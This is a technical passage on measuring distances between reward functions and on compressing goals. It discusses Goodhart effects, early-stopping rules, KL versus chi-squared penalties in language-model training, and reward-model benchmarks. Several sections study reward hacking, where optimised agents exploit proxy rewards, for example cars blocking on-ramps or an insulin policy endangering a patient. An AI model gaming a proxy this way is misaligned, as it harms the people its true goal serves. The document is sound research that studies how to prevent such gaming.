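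For a guarantee in a large environment, L∞ and the range norm are therefore better than L1 and L2, but neither can be estimated reliably from a random sample. A sample of 10,000 from the million outcomes would miss the misjudged one 99 per cent of the time, and the estimated distance would then be zero under every norm. As with Mirage, the designer has to search for the largest disagreement instead. If inspecting the two goals doesn't reveal it, the designer can train one agent to maximise the difference between the two scaled rewards and another to minimise it. A large gap is evidence against the compressed goal, but a small gap may only mean that the agents searched badly.

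## When the approximation is optimised only partly, as in language-model training

The bounds in the previous section cover every policy, including the most extreme one an agent could find. Most agents stop well short of that extreme, because training ends when the budget runs out or because designers penalise departures from a policy they trust. In the earlier example of a choice among 1,000 outcomes, the approximation scores 999 correctly but gives its highest score to the worst one, so the loss depends on whether the agent optimises far enough to choose that outcome.

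| Agent picks at random from | Average true utility |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 outcomes | 0.50 |
| The 100 with the highest scores | 0.93 |
| The 10 with the highest scores | 0.80 |
| The one with the highest score | −1.00 |

The Pearson distance between the two lists of utilities is 0.114 in every row. Moderate optimisation nearly doubles the average utility, but full optimisation leads to the worst outcome.

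### Why true return can rise and then fall

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it with the geometry behind STARC, in which each policy is a point in a polytope of occupancy measures. The paper measures the distance between the true and compressed rewards by the angle θ between their projections.

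If an agent starts inside the polytope and always changes its policy in the direction that raises the compressed return fastest, it first moves straight along the projected compressed reward. This also raises the true return if θ is below 90 degrees. The can-collecting robot's signs-only goal meets this condition, with θ at 72 degrees. For the goal without the rescue penalty, θ is 128 degrees, so optimising it lowers the true return from the first step.

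Eventually the agent reaches a face of the polytope, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero. It can only continue along that face, in a direction less aligned with the compressed reward. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward, the true return starts to fall.

For example, suppose options A, B and C have true utilities of 0, 3 and 2, but the compressed goal gives them 0, 2 and 3. The angle between the two goals is 38 degrees. The agent starts by choosing each option a third of the time.

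| Stage | Chance of A, B, C | Compressed utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| A reaches zero | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Fully optimised | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 |

At first the agent mostly gives up A, which both goals rank last. Once A is gone, the only way to raise the compressed utility is to replace B with C, and the two goals rank B and C differently.

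Karwowski and colleagues prove that each time such a path turns, it gains less compressed return per unit of movement. Its direction therefore moves further from that of the compressed reward, which makes a drop in true return more likely late in training.

### A rule for stopping

If the path is at an angle φ to the compressed reward, the true reward could be as much as θ + φ from the path. Further optimisation is safe for every possible true reward within θ as long as θ + φ is at most 90 degrees. The stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues expresses this in quantities an agent can measure. It stops as soon as

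gain in compressed return / distance moved in the polytope < sin θ × length of the projected compressed reward.

In the example with three options, the right-hand side is 0.62 × 2.16 = 1.34. The first stage gains 2.16 per unit of distance and the second gains 0.71, so the agent stops when A reaches zero, at the highest true utility on its path. If the designer knew that θ was at most 19 degrees, the threshold would be just under 0.71 and the agent could safely optimise all the way. In this example, 19 degrees corresponds to a Pearson distance of 0.165. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its theorem has it right.)

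The rule is conservative because it stops optimisation when even one possible true reward would fall, although most others might still rise. If the compressed goal in the example were exactly right, stopping early would give up 0.4 points out of a range of 3. Karwowski and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the stopped policy can fall short of the best one. In the example, that limit is 2.3 points and the actual shortfall is 0.6.

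One study measured how often true return drops as an approximate reward is optimised. It used grids, trees and random environments, and drew pairs of random reward functions. The first function in each pair was the true reward, and mixtures of the two were the approximations. True return rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. This frequency depends on how many of the mixtures were close to the true reward, so it doesn't carry over to compressed goals in general.

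Stopping early prevented every drop, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when θ was small. If the designer's estimate of θ is too low, the rule may give no protection.

A designer who has the full goal could measure true return during training and stop when it falls. The rule would be more useful to an agent that keeps learning after the designer has left, since θ is only one extra number to store. But the agent would also have to estimate its own occupancy measure, and in a large environment that estimate can be noisy and take a lot of computation.

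### Correlation under a reference policy

A small angle between two reward functions requires agreement across the whole polytope. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires agreement only on what a chosen base policy does. In one example, a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short journey times, and the proxy is a high average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speeds go with shorter journey times. But when the self-driving cars optimise average speed, they block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

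"Correlated Proxies: A New Definition and Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking" defines a proxy as r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. A Pearson distance of d corresponds to r = 1 − 2d². The paper defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising such a proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy.

If R₁ is the true reward, R₂ the proxy and π₀ the base policy, then

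(J₁(π) − J₁(π₀)) / σ₁ ≥ (1/r) × [ (J₂(π) − J₂(π₀)) / σ₂ − √((1 − r²) χ²) ].

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy, and returns are multiplied by 1 − γ so that the visit frequencies add up to 1. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure departs from the base policy's. It equals the new policy's frequency for each state and action divided by the base policy's, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1.

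Chi-squared appears because of how the proof separates the reliable part of the proxy from the rest. Laidlaw and colleagues standardise both rewards and subtract r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the base policy, and an agent can gain from it only by changing how often it visits each state and action. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a general limit on sums of products, caps that gain at the remainder's standard deviation times the square root of χ².

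For the choice among 1,000 outcomes, r is 0.974 if the base policy picks at random. The table gives the KL divergence and compares the guaranteed change in true utility with the actual change, both in standard deviations.

| Agent picks from | χ² | KL divergence | Guaranteed change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 9 | 2.3 | +0.91 | +1.48 |
| Top 10 | 99 | 4.6 | −0.52 | +1.02 |
| Top 1 | 999 | 6.9 | −5.22 | −5.12 |

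The theorem guarantees an improvement for the top 100 and is nearly exact for the top 1. Chi-squared has a similar role to K in EPIC's bound, but it averages the ratio of frequencies instead of bounding the largest one. It also applies to whatever policy the agent has reached.

The theorem doesn't cover policies that do things the base policy never does. Its guarantee may also be too conservative to allow any progress. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both returns but no policy raises the guaranteed change above zero.

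Potential shaping can also lower the correlation, which a designer can avoid by applying the theorem to canonical rewards.

### What the penalty should measure

KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio between new and old frequencies, so it penalises rare, extreme behaviour only lightly. Going from the top 100 to the top 1 triples the KL divergence but raises the square root of χ² from 3 to 32. The contrast is greater in the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, where the KL divergence is about 0.00015 and χ² is about 100.

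The penalties used in language-model training also compare the probabilities of actions, not of the states they lead to. In a long task, small changes in action can add up. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a policy gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy left the patient's glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad class of penalties on action probabilities, including KL, can't guarantee an improvement in true return.

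The table gives the median true return over five runs for each penalty in five tasks, using whichever penalty strength worked best. The penalty on occupancies covers both states and actions. For the language model, which writes a single answer to each prompt, it is the same as a penalty on actions.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancies | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
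| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the optimised policy did worse than the base policy in every task. The chi-squared penalty beat KL on actions in every task, but for the language model the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation across the KL runs, 0.27. In pandemic control, KL on state occupancies did better than both, at −10.24, but recovered only about a fifth of the gain available from the true reward.

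Picking the best penalty strength also requires the true reward, which someone with only a proxy doesn't have. Occupancy penalties need an extra neural network, trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's.

### One prompt, one answer

In the simplest form of language-model training, the model reads a prompt, writes an answer and receives a score from a reward model, a network usually trained on human comparisons of answers. The task then ends, so potential shaping can only add the same constant to the score of every answer to a given prompt. There is also no random next state over which reward could be redistributed. Canonicalisation therefore only subtracts each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers.

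Subtracting each prompt's average score before computing the distance can change the result completely. Suppose two answers to an easy prompt have true scores of 8 and 9, and two answers to a hard prompt have true scores of 1 and 2. A reward model gives the first pair 9 and 8 and the second pair 2 and 1. Across all four answers, the correlation is 0.96 and the Pearson distance is 0.14, because both sets of scores are much higher for the easy prompt. Yet for each prompt, the reward model gives the worse answer the higher score. After subtracting each prompt's average, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1, the maximum.

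Each set of centred scores should then be divided by its own norm, computed over all prompts. Normalising each prompt separately would hide errors in how much the choice of answer matters on one prompt compared with another.

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) also centres scores in this way when predicting the result of training under a KL penalty. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. If an answer's score is too high by 1, its probability relative to correctly scored answers is too high by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

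In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026), Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues show in a simplified mathematical model that lowering β brings the policy closer to the highest rewards but also makes the reward model's errors more harmful. In the choice among 1,000 outcomes, an agent that starts by picking at random has an average true utility of 0.85 at β = 0.1 and 0.70 at β = 0.05. At β = 0.01, it picks the worst outcome more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

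### Accuracy on pairs of answers

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the right order. One minus the accuracy works as a distance, but it compares rankings of sampled outputs rather than the returns of policies. Like a sensible reward distance, it stays the same if all scores are multiplied by a positive constant or if a constant is added to all of a prompt's scores. The added constant has no effect because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt.

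However, accuracy also ignores the size of every difference. Squaring the medals' values in the earlier example leaves accuracy at 100 per cent but reverses the choice between the silver and the coin toss. The sizes also matter for a partly trained language model, because it samples its answers from a probability distribution.

High accuracy can also hide a rare but disastrous error. In the choice among 1,000 outcomes, the approximation misorders only the 999 pairs that include the overrated outcome. There are 499,500 pairs in total, so its accuracy is 99.8 per cent.

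Even a perfectly accurate reward model doesn't ensure useful training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which measures how widely the scores differ among answers the language model is likely to write. If likely answers all get nearly the same score, training only weakly favours one over another. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power of −1/3, so reducing the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times as long.

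One experiment used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, with a high-quality reward model as the true reward. Five reward models were trained on different data, and a sixth was made by shrinking the gaps between true scores without changing their order. All six used the same overall scale. The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with the rise in true reward after one pass through the training prompts.

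| Measure | Correlation with rise in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from a standard dataset | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

Six reward models is a very small sample, and the one with perfect accuracy was deliberately designed so that a language model would learn slowly from it. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy isn't always negatively correlated with improvement.

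Early in training, agents trained on a learned reward model improved on the true reward faster than agents trained on the true reward itself. This is another sign that a reward distance can't predict how quickly an agent will learn. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and could reverse.

Variance also depends on which language model is learning. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between language models. Training with the highest-variance reward model increased the scores it gave the most, but the true reward didn't rise as much because that reward model was inaccurate.

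### Predicting the result of training

Accuracy predicts results well when the reward model only selects among finished answers. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal here, because the size of the differences between scores doesn't affect which answer ranks first.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most of them, the reward model must identify the one correct answer among four. They tested 113 reward models on the benchmark and also used each to pick the best of 16 answers in tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and performance on these tasks was 0.87.

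The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar performance. Some top-scoring reward models hardly helped because they were built from a different base model than the language model they trained. Results were also worse when the reward model had learned from a different kind of prompt.

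*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after training.

PoEM predicts the trained policy itself. It takes several copies of a language model, each trained on a different reward, and combines the changes in their answer probabilities to imitate training on a new reward. When the new reward was a weighted sum of old ones learned from preferences, PoEM recovered 78 to 108 per cent of the gain from actual training.

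For other rewards, Hamidieh and colleagues calculate a coverage score before making the prediction. They centre the new reward's scores within each prompt and find the closest match that the existing copies can produce. The coverage score is 1 minus the ratio of the match's squared error to the sum of the squared centred scores. This calculation resembles the NPEC distance described earlier.

A prediction counted as a failure if it recovered less than half of training's gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the original model was. Of the 23 predictions with higher coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with lower coverage. But coverage isn't comparable between sets of reward models. In one set it was near zero, yet the predictions still recovered more than half of the gain. Coverage can also miss rare answers that exploit the new reward if none appear in the sample used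 to calculate it.

### Whether anyone uses EPIC or STARC here

EPIC and STARC don't appear to be standard practice for language models, though isolated uses may exist. The benchmarks that Malik and colleagues compare with their own all measure accuracy or agreement with human or AI judgements. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends EPIC, DARD and STARC for data that include true rewards, but gives no example with a language model. Karwowski and colleagues use a STARC distance, but only in small simulated environments. Laidlaw and colleagues apply their correlation to a language model. It is closely related to the Pearson distance, but its definition doesn't centre the scores within each prompt.

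Reward distances are hard to measure in language-model training partly because human comparisons show which answer is better but give no true score to compare with the reward model's. Experiments that use a stronger reward model as the truth avoid this problem because both models can score the same answers. A centred distance would then need little more than subtracting each prompt's average score and calculating a correlation. Measuring it on the language model's answers at several points in training would show whether the two sets of scores become less correlated as optimisation continues.

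## Reward distance as the distortion measure when a goal is compressed

Rate-distortion theory gives the smallest number of bits that can represent something when some error is acceptable. Claude Shannon developed it for communication, but it works for anything that has a probability distribution and a measure of error. For a goal, a reward distance can measure the error.

### Source, code, rate and distortion

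Suppose a factory builds agents that each choose one of 22 outcomes. For every customer, one outcome is worth 0, twenty are worth 6 and one is worth 10, but which outcome is which varies by customer. The source is the probability distribution over the goals the factory may have to store. Here there are 22 × 21 = 462 possible goals, all equally likely. If every customer had the same goal, the factory could build it into the hardware, and the goal would count as zero bits in the theory, however complicated it was.

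A code turns each goal X into a stored version Z, possibly with some randomness. Its rate is the mutual information I(X; Z), the average number of bits that the stored version reveals about the original. The distortion d(X, Z) is the cost of using Z in place of X. The rate-distortion function is the lowest rate of any code whose average distortion is at most D:

R(D) = min I(X; Z) subject to E[d(X, Z)] ≤ D

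Storing one of 462 equally likely goals exactly takes log₂ 462 = 8.85 bits. If the agent only has to pick the best outcome, the position of the 10 is enough, which takes log₂ 22 = 4.46 bits. Accepting some loss lowers the number of bits, called the rate, further. When regret is the distortion measure, Walsh calls the curve relating rate to distortion a rate-regret function. Under the best code, the probability of each action is proportional to its overall frequency times exp(−β × regret), where a larger β means less loss and a higher rate. For the 22 outcomes, this formula gives the following curve.

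| Tolerated average loss | Fewest bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.46 |
| 1 | 2.57 |
| 2 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.40 |
| 4.09 | 0 |

The last row shows the average loss of an agent that picks at random. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) note in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* that a rate-distortion curve never rises and is convex. Here the first point of tolerated loss saves 1.89 bits and the third saves 0.90.

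The loss for a single goal can be far above the curve, because codes generally approach the curve only by encoding many items together. Two bits allow four messages. With one goal to store, the factory can do no better than to assign each message a different outcome and send the message whose outcome is worth most. The outcome worth 10 is among those four only 18 per cent of the time, so the average loss is 3.27, compared with about 1.4 on the curve at two bits. A goal that covers thousands of separate choices can get much closer to the curve, because one code can encode all the choices together.

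### One bit per outcome

Now suppose the agent must store a reward for every outcome instead of just a recommendation, and has room for one bit per outcome plus the two values the bit can stand for. One code keeps the 0 exact and gives the other 21 outcomes their average, 6.19. Another keeps the 10 exact and gives the rest their average, 5.71. Both codes have a rate of 4.46 bits, because each identifies only which outcome keeps its exact reward.

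| Measure | Code that sets the 0 apart | Code that sets the 10 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 15.2 | 34.3 |
| Largest loss from the best-rated choice | 4 | 0 |
| The same, once the 10 is unavailable | 0 | 6 |
| Worst normalised regret over all pairs | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Pearson distance | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Squared error is lower for the code that sets the 0 apart. An agent that optimises this code can't tell the 10 from the 6s, so it can lose 4 of the 10 points available. The regret between optimal choices is lower for the code that sets the 10 apart, which loses nothing as long as the 10 is available. If the 10 is unavailable, that code rates all the remaining outcomes equally, so the agent may choose the 0 and lose all 6 points still available. All-pairs regret accounts for this possibility and is lower for the code that sets the 0 apart, at 0.4 compared with 0.6 for the other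 code. The range distance gives the same two numbers here.

The two codes use the same number of bits, so whether the agent forgets what is best or what is worst depends only on the distortion measure.

Squared error and all-pairs regret can also rank groupings differently. Suppose one outcome is worth 0, ten are worth 6 and eleven are worth 10. Merging the 0 with the 6s gives a squared error of 32.7, while merging the 6s with the 10s gives 83.8. The first is lower because it leaves only one outcome far from its group's average. All-pairs regret is still lower when the 0 is kept separate, because mistaking a 0 for a 6 loses more reward than mistaking a 6 for a 10, however rare the 0 is.

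In one-off choices like these, minimizing either EPIC with uniform coverage or the STARC distance based on the smallest L2 representative always gives the same groups as minimizing squared error, because the grouping with the smallest squared error is also the one whose averages correlate best with the true values. These distances ignore scale, but they still give more weight to values that many outcomes share.

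### The options an agent expects

The best code also depends on which outcomes the agent can choose from. The next table gives the average loss when only a random selection of the original 22 outcomes is available. The agent picks at random among the available outcomes with the highest rating in its code.

| Outcomes available | Code that sets the 0 apart | Code that sets the 10 apart |
|---|---|---|
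| 2 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.16 |
| 22 | 3.81 | 0 |

When two outcomes are available, both codes confuse the same number of pairs, but the code that sets the 10 apart confuses pairs where a wrong choice loses more reward. When three or more are available, that code does better on average, because the 10 is more likely to be among them and, when it isn't, the agent is less likely to pick the 0 by chance.

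A designer who can predict the agent's options can use the average loss over them as the distortion measure. All-pairs regret is more suitable when the designer can't predict the options and an unexpected loss could do serious harm. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, use a similar argument to explain why animals have preferences at all. Individuals can observe local conditions that are too new for a fixed response to have evolved, so natural selection favours a utility function that they can apply to whatever options they find.

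### Compressing beliefs, environments and percepts

The closest theory in reinforcement learning is in *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022), which studies an agent that knows neither the rewards nor the dynamics of its environment. In each episode, the agent draws one possible environment from its beliefs, compresses it, and follows the policy that is optimal for the compressed version. The source being compressed is the agent's current beliefs about the whole environment, and the reward function is only one part of them.

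One of their two distortion measures is based on value equivalence. Two environments are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if one step of planning gives the same result in both. A step of planning adds the expected immediate reward to the expected value of the next state. The distortion is the largest squared difference between the two environments' results over all the states, policies and value functions considered. Considering fewer policies or value functions never increases the number of bits required. The other distortion measure is the largest squared difference in optimal Q-values over all states, actions and time steps.

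For the Q-value measure, Arumugam and Van Roy prove that the average regret per episode, over K episodes of H steps, is at most

√(ΓR / K) + 2(H + 1)√D(R).

R is the agent's capacity for information, and D(R) is the smallest average distortion possible at that capacity. Γ is an upper limit on the squared regret per unit of information gained. The first term is the regret from learning the compressed environment, and it shrinks towards zero with more episodes. The second is the regret from compression, which does not shrink. With ten steps per episode, rewards between 0 and 1, and a distortion of 0.0001, the regret from compression is at most 0.22 points per episode out of a possible 10. The theorem assumes that a finite Γ exists. Arumugam and Van Roy leave proving this to future work, along with how to run the algorithm in large environments.

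In one example, an agent performs many tasks at once, and rewards in the nth task are at most 1/n. An agent with limited capacity can learn the first few tasks and lose little reward by ignoring the rest. But both distortion measures are sensitive to potential shaping, which changes Q-values without changing decisions, so a code designed for these measures may use bits to encode differences that don't matter.

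*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) had already used the regret of a single choice as the distortion, in problems where an agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* simulates such an agent with three actions, whose expected rewards it believes to be around −1, 0 and 1. The agent maximises its utility minus a penalty for each unit of information that passes from its beliefs to its choice. When the penalty is small, the agent explores all three actions. As the penalty rises, it drops the worst action, then the middle one. When the penalty is very large, it chooses almost at random. This near-random choice probably comes from stopping the algorithm too early, because always taking the best action also uses no information and gives a higher expected reward.

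Marzen and DeDeo (2015), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, apply the theory to perception. They measure distortion by the harm to an animal of mistaking one state of the world for another. This harm need not be symmetric, since mistaking a tiger for a bush is worse than the reverse. If many states are almost harmless to confuse, the number of bits the animal needs levels off as the world grows more complex. In one of their models, an animal that accepts 1 per cent of the harm from random guessing never needs more than about 6.6 bits. But if every confusion does some minimum harm, keeping the average harm below that minimum takes a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

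Engineers use similar methods for data. *Goal-oriented compression for Lₚ-norm-type goal functions* (2024) presents a compression code for scheduling power consumption that minimises the expected loss from the resulting decisions instead of the squared error in the data. All this work compresses a belief, a model, a percept or a set of data, and the agent's goal is at most one part of what is compressed.

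### Compressing the reward function itself

In economics, *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) studies the compression of utility by modelling a person who can distinguish only a few levels of value. The person is offered two random options and picks the one on the higher level, or chooses at random if both are on the same level. To make mistakes as rare as possible, the boundaries between levels should divide the options into equally likely groups. To lose as little value as possible, each boundary should lie at the average value of the options between the two boundaries next to it.

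Minimising mistakes and minimising lost value lead to different codes, much as squared error and regret do for the 22 outcomes. Suppose options near one value are eight times as common as options near another. With many levels, minimising mistakes puts eight times as many boundaries near the common value, while minimising lost value puts only four times as many there. Robson and colleagues credit the second result to Netzer (2009), who found in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* that the best utility function is steepest where choices are frequent and mistakes lose a lot of value.

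Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to the problem of a compressed goal. A designer encodes the true reward function in a message of k bits, and a highly capable agent builds a proxy from the message and optimises it. The number of bits k can't be less than the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy. Marklund and colleagues prove a lower limit on this information for any proxy that keeps the average true reward above a chosen safety threshold:

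bits ≥ (1 / attainability) × KL divergence between threshold and baseline

The baseline is roughly the true reward that an agent would get by optimising an unrelated goal. The KL divergence is between two biased coins whose probabilities of heads are the threshold and the baseline. Each outcome has an average probability, over possible environments, that an agent aiming for it could bring it about. Attainability is the highest of these averages. With a threshold of 0.5, a baseline of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million, the limit is 2.3 million bits.

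Attainability matters because the agent may be unable to reach the recommended outcome. The message therefore also needs a list of other safe outcomes, long enough to include one the agent can reach. Marklund and colleagues call this list a contingency plan. The code that sets the 10 apart does not include one.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that a coding agent might need millions or billions of terabytes, because describing one outcome in full could take terabytes. But in their derivation, the KL factor depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a billion is safe, identifying a safe one takes only about 30 bits. The theorem also assumes that knowing one outcome's reward doesn't help predict any other's. A second theorem lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, and the attainability factor falls to 1 if some group, such as the outcomes that leave things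 as they are, is always attainable. Still, 2.3 million bits is a lot for people to provide, since an answer to a yes-or-no question gives at most one bit.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a message with very little information can be useful if the agent optimises only weakly. Under mild conditions, for any positive number of bits, some proxy and strength of optimisation together do better than acting without information.

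Another way to compress many possible goals is to store a few features and represent each reward function as a weighted sum of them. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) looks for the features that give the highest regularised expected return over random tasks. The best features are reward functions whose advantages are largest relative to the size of the rewards. The advantages under a fixed policy are also the canonical rewards in VAL, so using these features tends to drop the parts of a reward function that canonicalisation would remove.

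When one compressed goal represents many people, the distortion measure also affects whose preferences get lost. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) covers voting rules that collect a limited number of bits from each voter about how much they value m alternatives. For these rules, distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best alternative's total value to the winner's. If voters' reports involve no randomness, electing a single winner with distortion d requires on the order of m/d bits per voter, ignoring logarithmic factors. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) replaces many people's rankings with a small collection of rankings and proposes three conditions for representing groups in proportion to their size.

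None of these studies uses a reward distance such as EPIC or STARC as its distortion measure, and there seems to be no published rate-distortion theory that does. One benefit of using such a distance would be that greater precision takes fewer bits. In the earlier example with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward table has 400 entries, but only 29 dimensions affect the ranking of policies once scale is ignored. When the tolerated error is already small, halving it takes about one more bit per dimension, so it takes about 400 more bits if error is measured on the raw rewards and about 29 if it is measured with a STARC distance.

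### Average and worst-case distortion

The rate-distortion function limits only the average distortion over all the goals in the source. At an average loss of 1 point, the best code for the 22 outcomes leads the agent to the outcome worth 10 points three quarters of the time, and almost always to one worth 6 points otherwise. An individual customer therefore almost always loses either nothing or 4 points.

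If the average range distance over all goals is 0.05, the average of their worst normalised regrets is at most 0.05, but up to a tenth of the goals could still have a worst regret of 0.5 or more. To guarantee a bound for every goal, the set of stored goals must include one within the tolerated distance of each possible goal. The number of bits is then the logarithm of the size of that set, even if some of the goals it covers are very unlikely.

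Arumugam and Van Roy's distortion measures take the worst case over states, but their code limits distortion only on average over the agent's beliefs. They prove that distortion can often exceed this limit. For example, suppose no single environment has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being within distortion D of the true one, and the rate at D is 10 bits. Then some code with an average distortion of at most D exceeds D at least 45 per cent of the time.

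Averaging can also hide an error within a single goal. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* measures how often a proxy gives the wrong value to a random state. In its example, an agent controls two railway switches. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. A proxy that gets the first three right but values the crash at 1 is wrong about only a quarter of the states, yet an agent that optimises it will cause the crash. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, so one wrong value would hardly affect the average. The paper proves that if people consider no state perfect, there is always a catastrophic proxy that is wrong about only one state.

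### Compressing more than once

An agent may have to compress its goal repeatedly, for example each time it passes the goal to a smaller agent. By the triangle inequality, ten compressions with a range distance of 0.02 each leave the final goal within 0.2 of the original, so the normalised regret is at most 0.2. The errors add up fully only if they all point in the same direction, which a designer can't generally rule out.

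The regret between optimal choices gives no such guarantee. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 6 and 10. A first compression stores them as 9, 0 and 10, which causes no regret because the third outcome is still the best. A second compression changes the stored values to 10, 0 and 9, so the agent picks the first outcome, which is only 1 point worse than the best under the first compression's values. The regret is 0 and 10 per cent of the range for the two stages, but 100 per cent under the original values. The range distances for the two stages are 1.5 and 0.2, so the problem is already visible at the first compression.

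Later compressions can't recover what earlier ones lost. The data-processing inequality, which Arumugam and Van Roy state, implies that a version computed only from a compressed goal contains no more information about the original than the compressed goal does. If the original still exists, it is safer to compress it afresh each time. Arumugam and Van Roy's agent does something similar, since in every episode it compresses its current beliefs instead of the previous compressed environment.

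### Measuring the distance from a goal the agent can't hold

Computing the distance between the full and compressed goals requires access to both. An agent that compresses its goal because it can't hold the original may therefore be unable to measure what it has lost.

An agent with limited memory can still calculate an EPIC distance if it can look up true rewards one at a time, for instance on a slow disk. It can do this with a few running totals and one average per state for each goal, so the main limit is time. The problem is harder if the original goal no longer exists or nobody ever wrote it down.

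Sampling saves time but easily misses rare errors. In the railway example with 20 switches, finding a single wrong value with 95 per cent probability would take about 3.1 million random draws, three times the number of settings.

The agent could instead use a stand-in for the original goal, as Gleave and colleagues suggest for EPIC, but someone with access to the full goal has to measure the stand-in's error at least once. If the stand-in is 0.05 from the original, the agent can't show that any compressed goal is closer to the original than 0.05. The stand-in also has to fit in memory.

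An outside evaluator with more memory, such as the designer, could calculate the distance and give it to the agent along with the compressed goal. The distance would take up only a few bits, and the agent could use it to decide how strongly to optimise. But a STARC distance holds only for the dynamics used to calculate it, so the agent would need a new one whenever its environment changed. Marklund and colleagues recommend continued contact between the designer and the agent for a similar reason. It lets the designer correct the agent's behaviour and lets the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

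An agent can sometimes improve its code without measuring the loss. In Robson and colleagues' model, whenever an option falls between two boundaries, both boundaries move slightly towards each other. Over time this divides the options into equally likely groups, even if the agent never knows how the options are distributed. The rule makes mistakes as rare as possible, and a modified version comes close to minimising the lost value, but neither version measures how much value is still being lost.

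For human values, the evaluator has much the same problem as the agent. People can judge particular outcomes, but nobody can supply the complete reward function that an exact distance requires. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes language model training as compressing human intent into much simpler evaluators, because true preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe.
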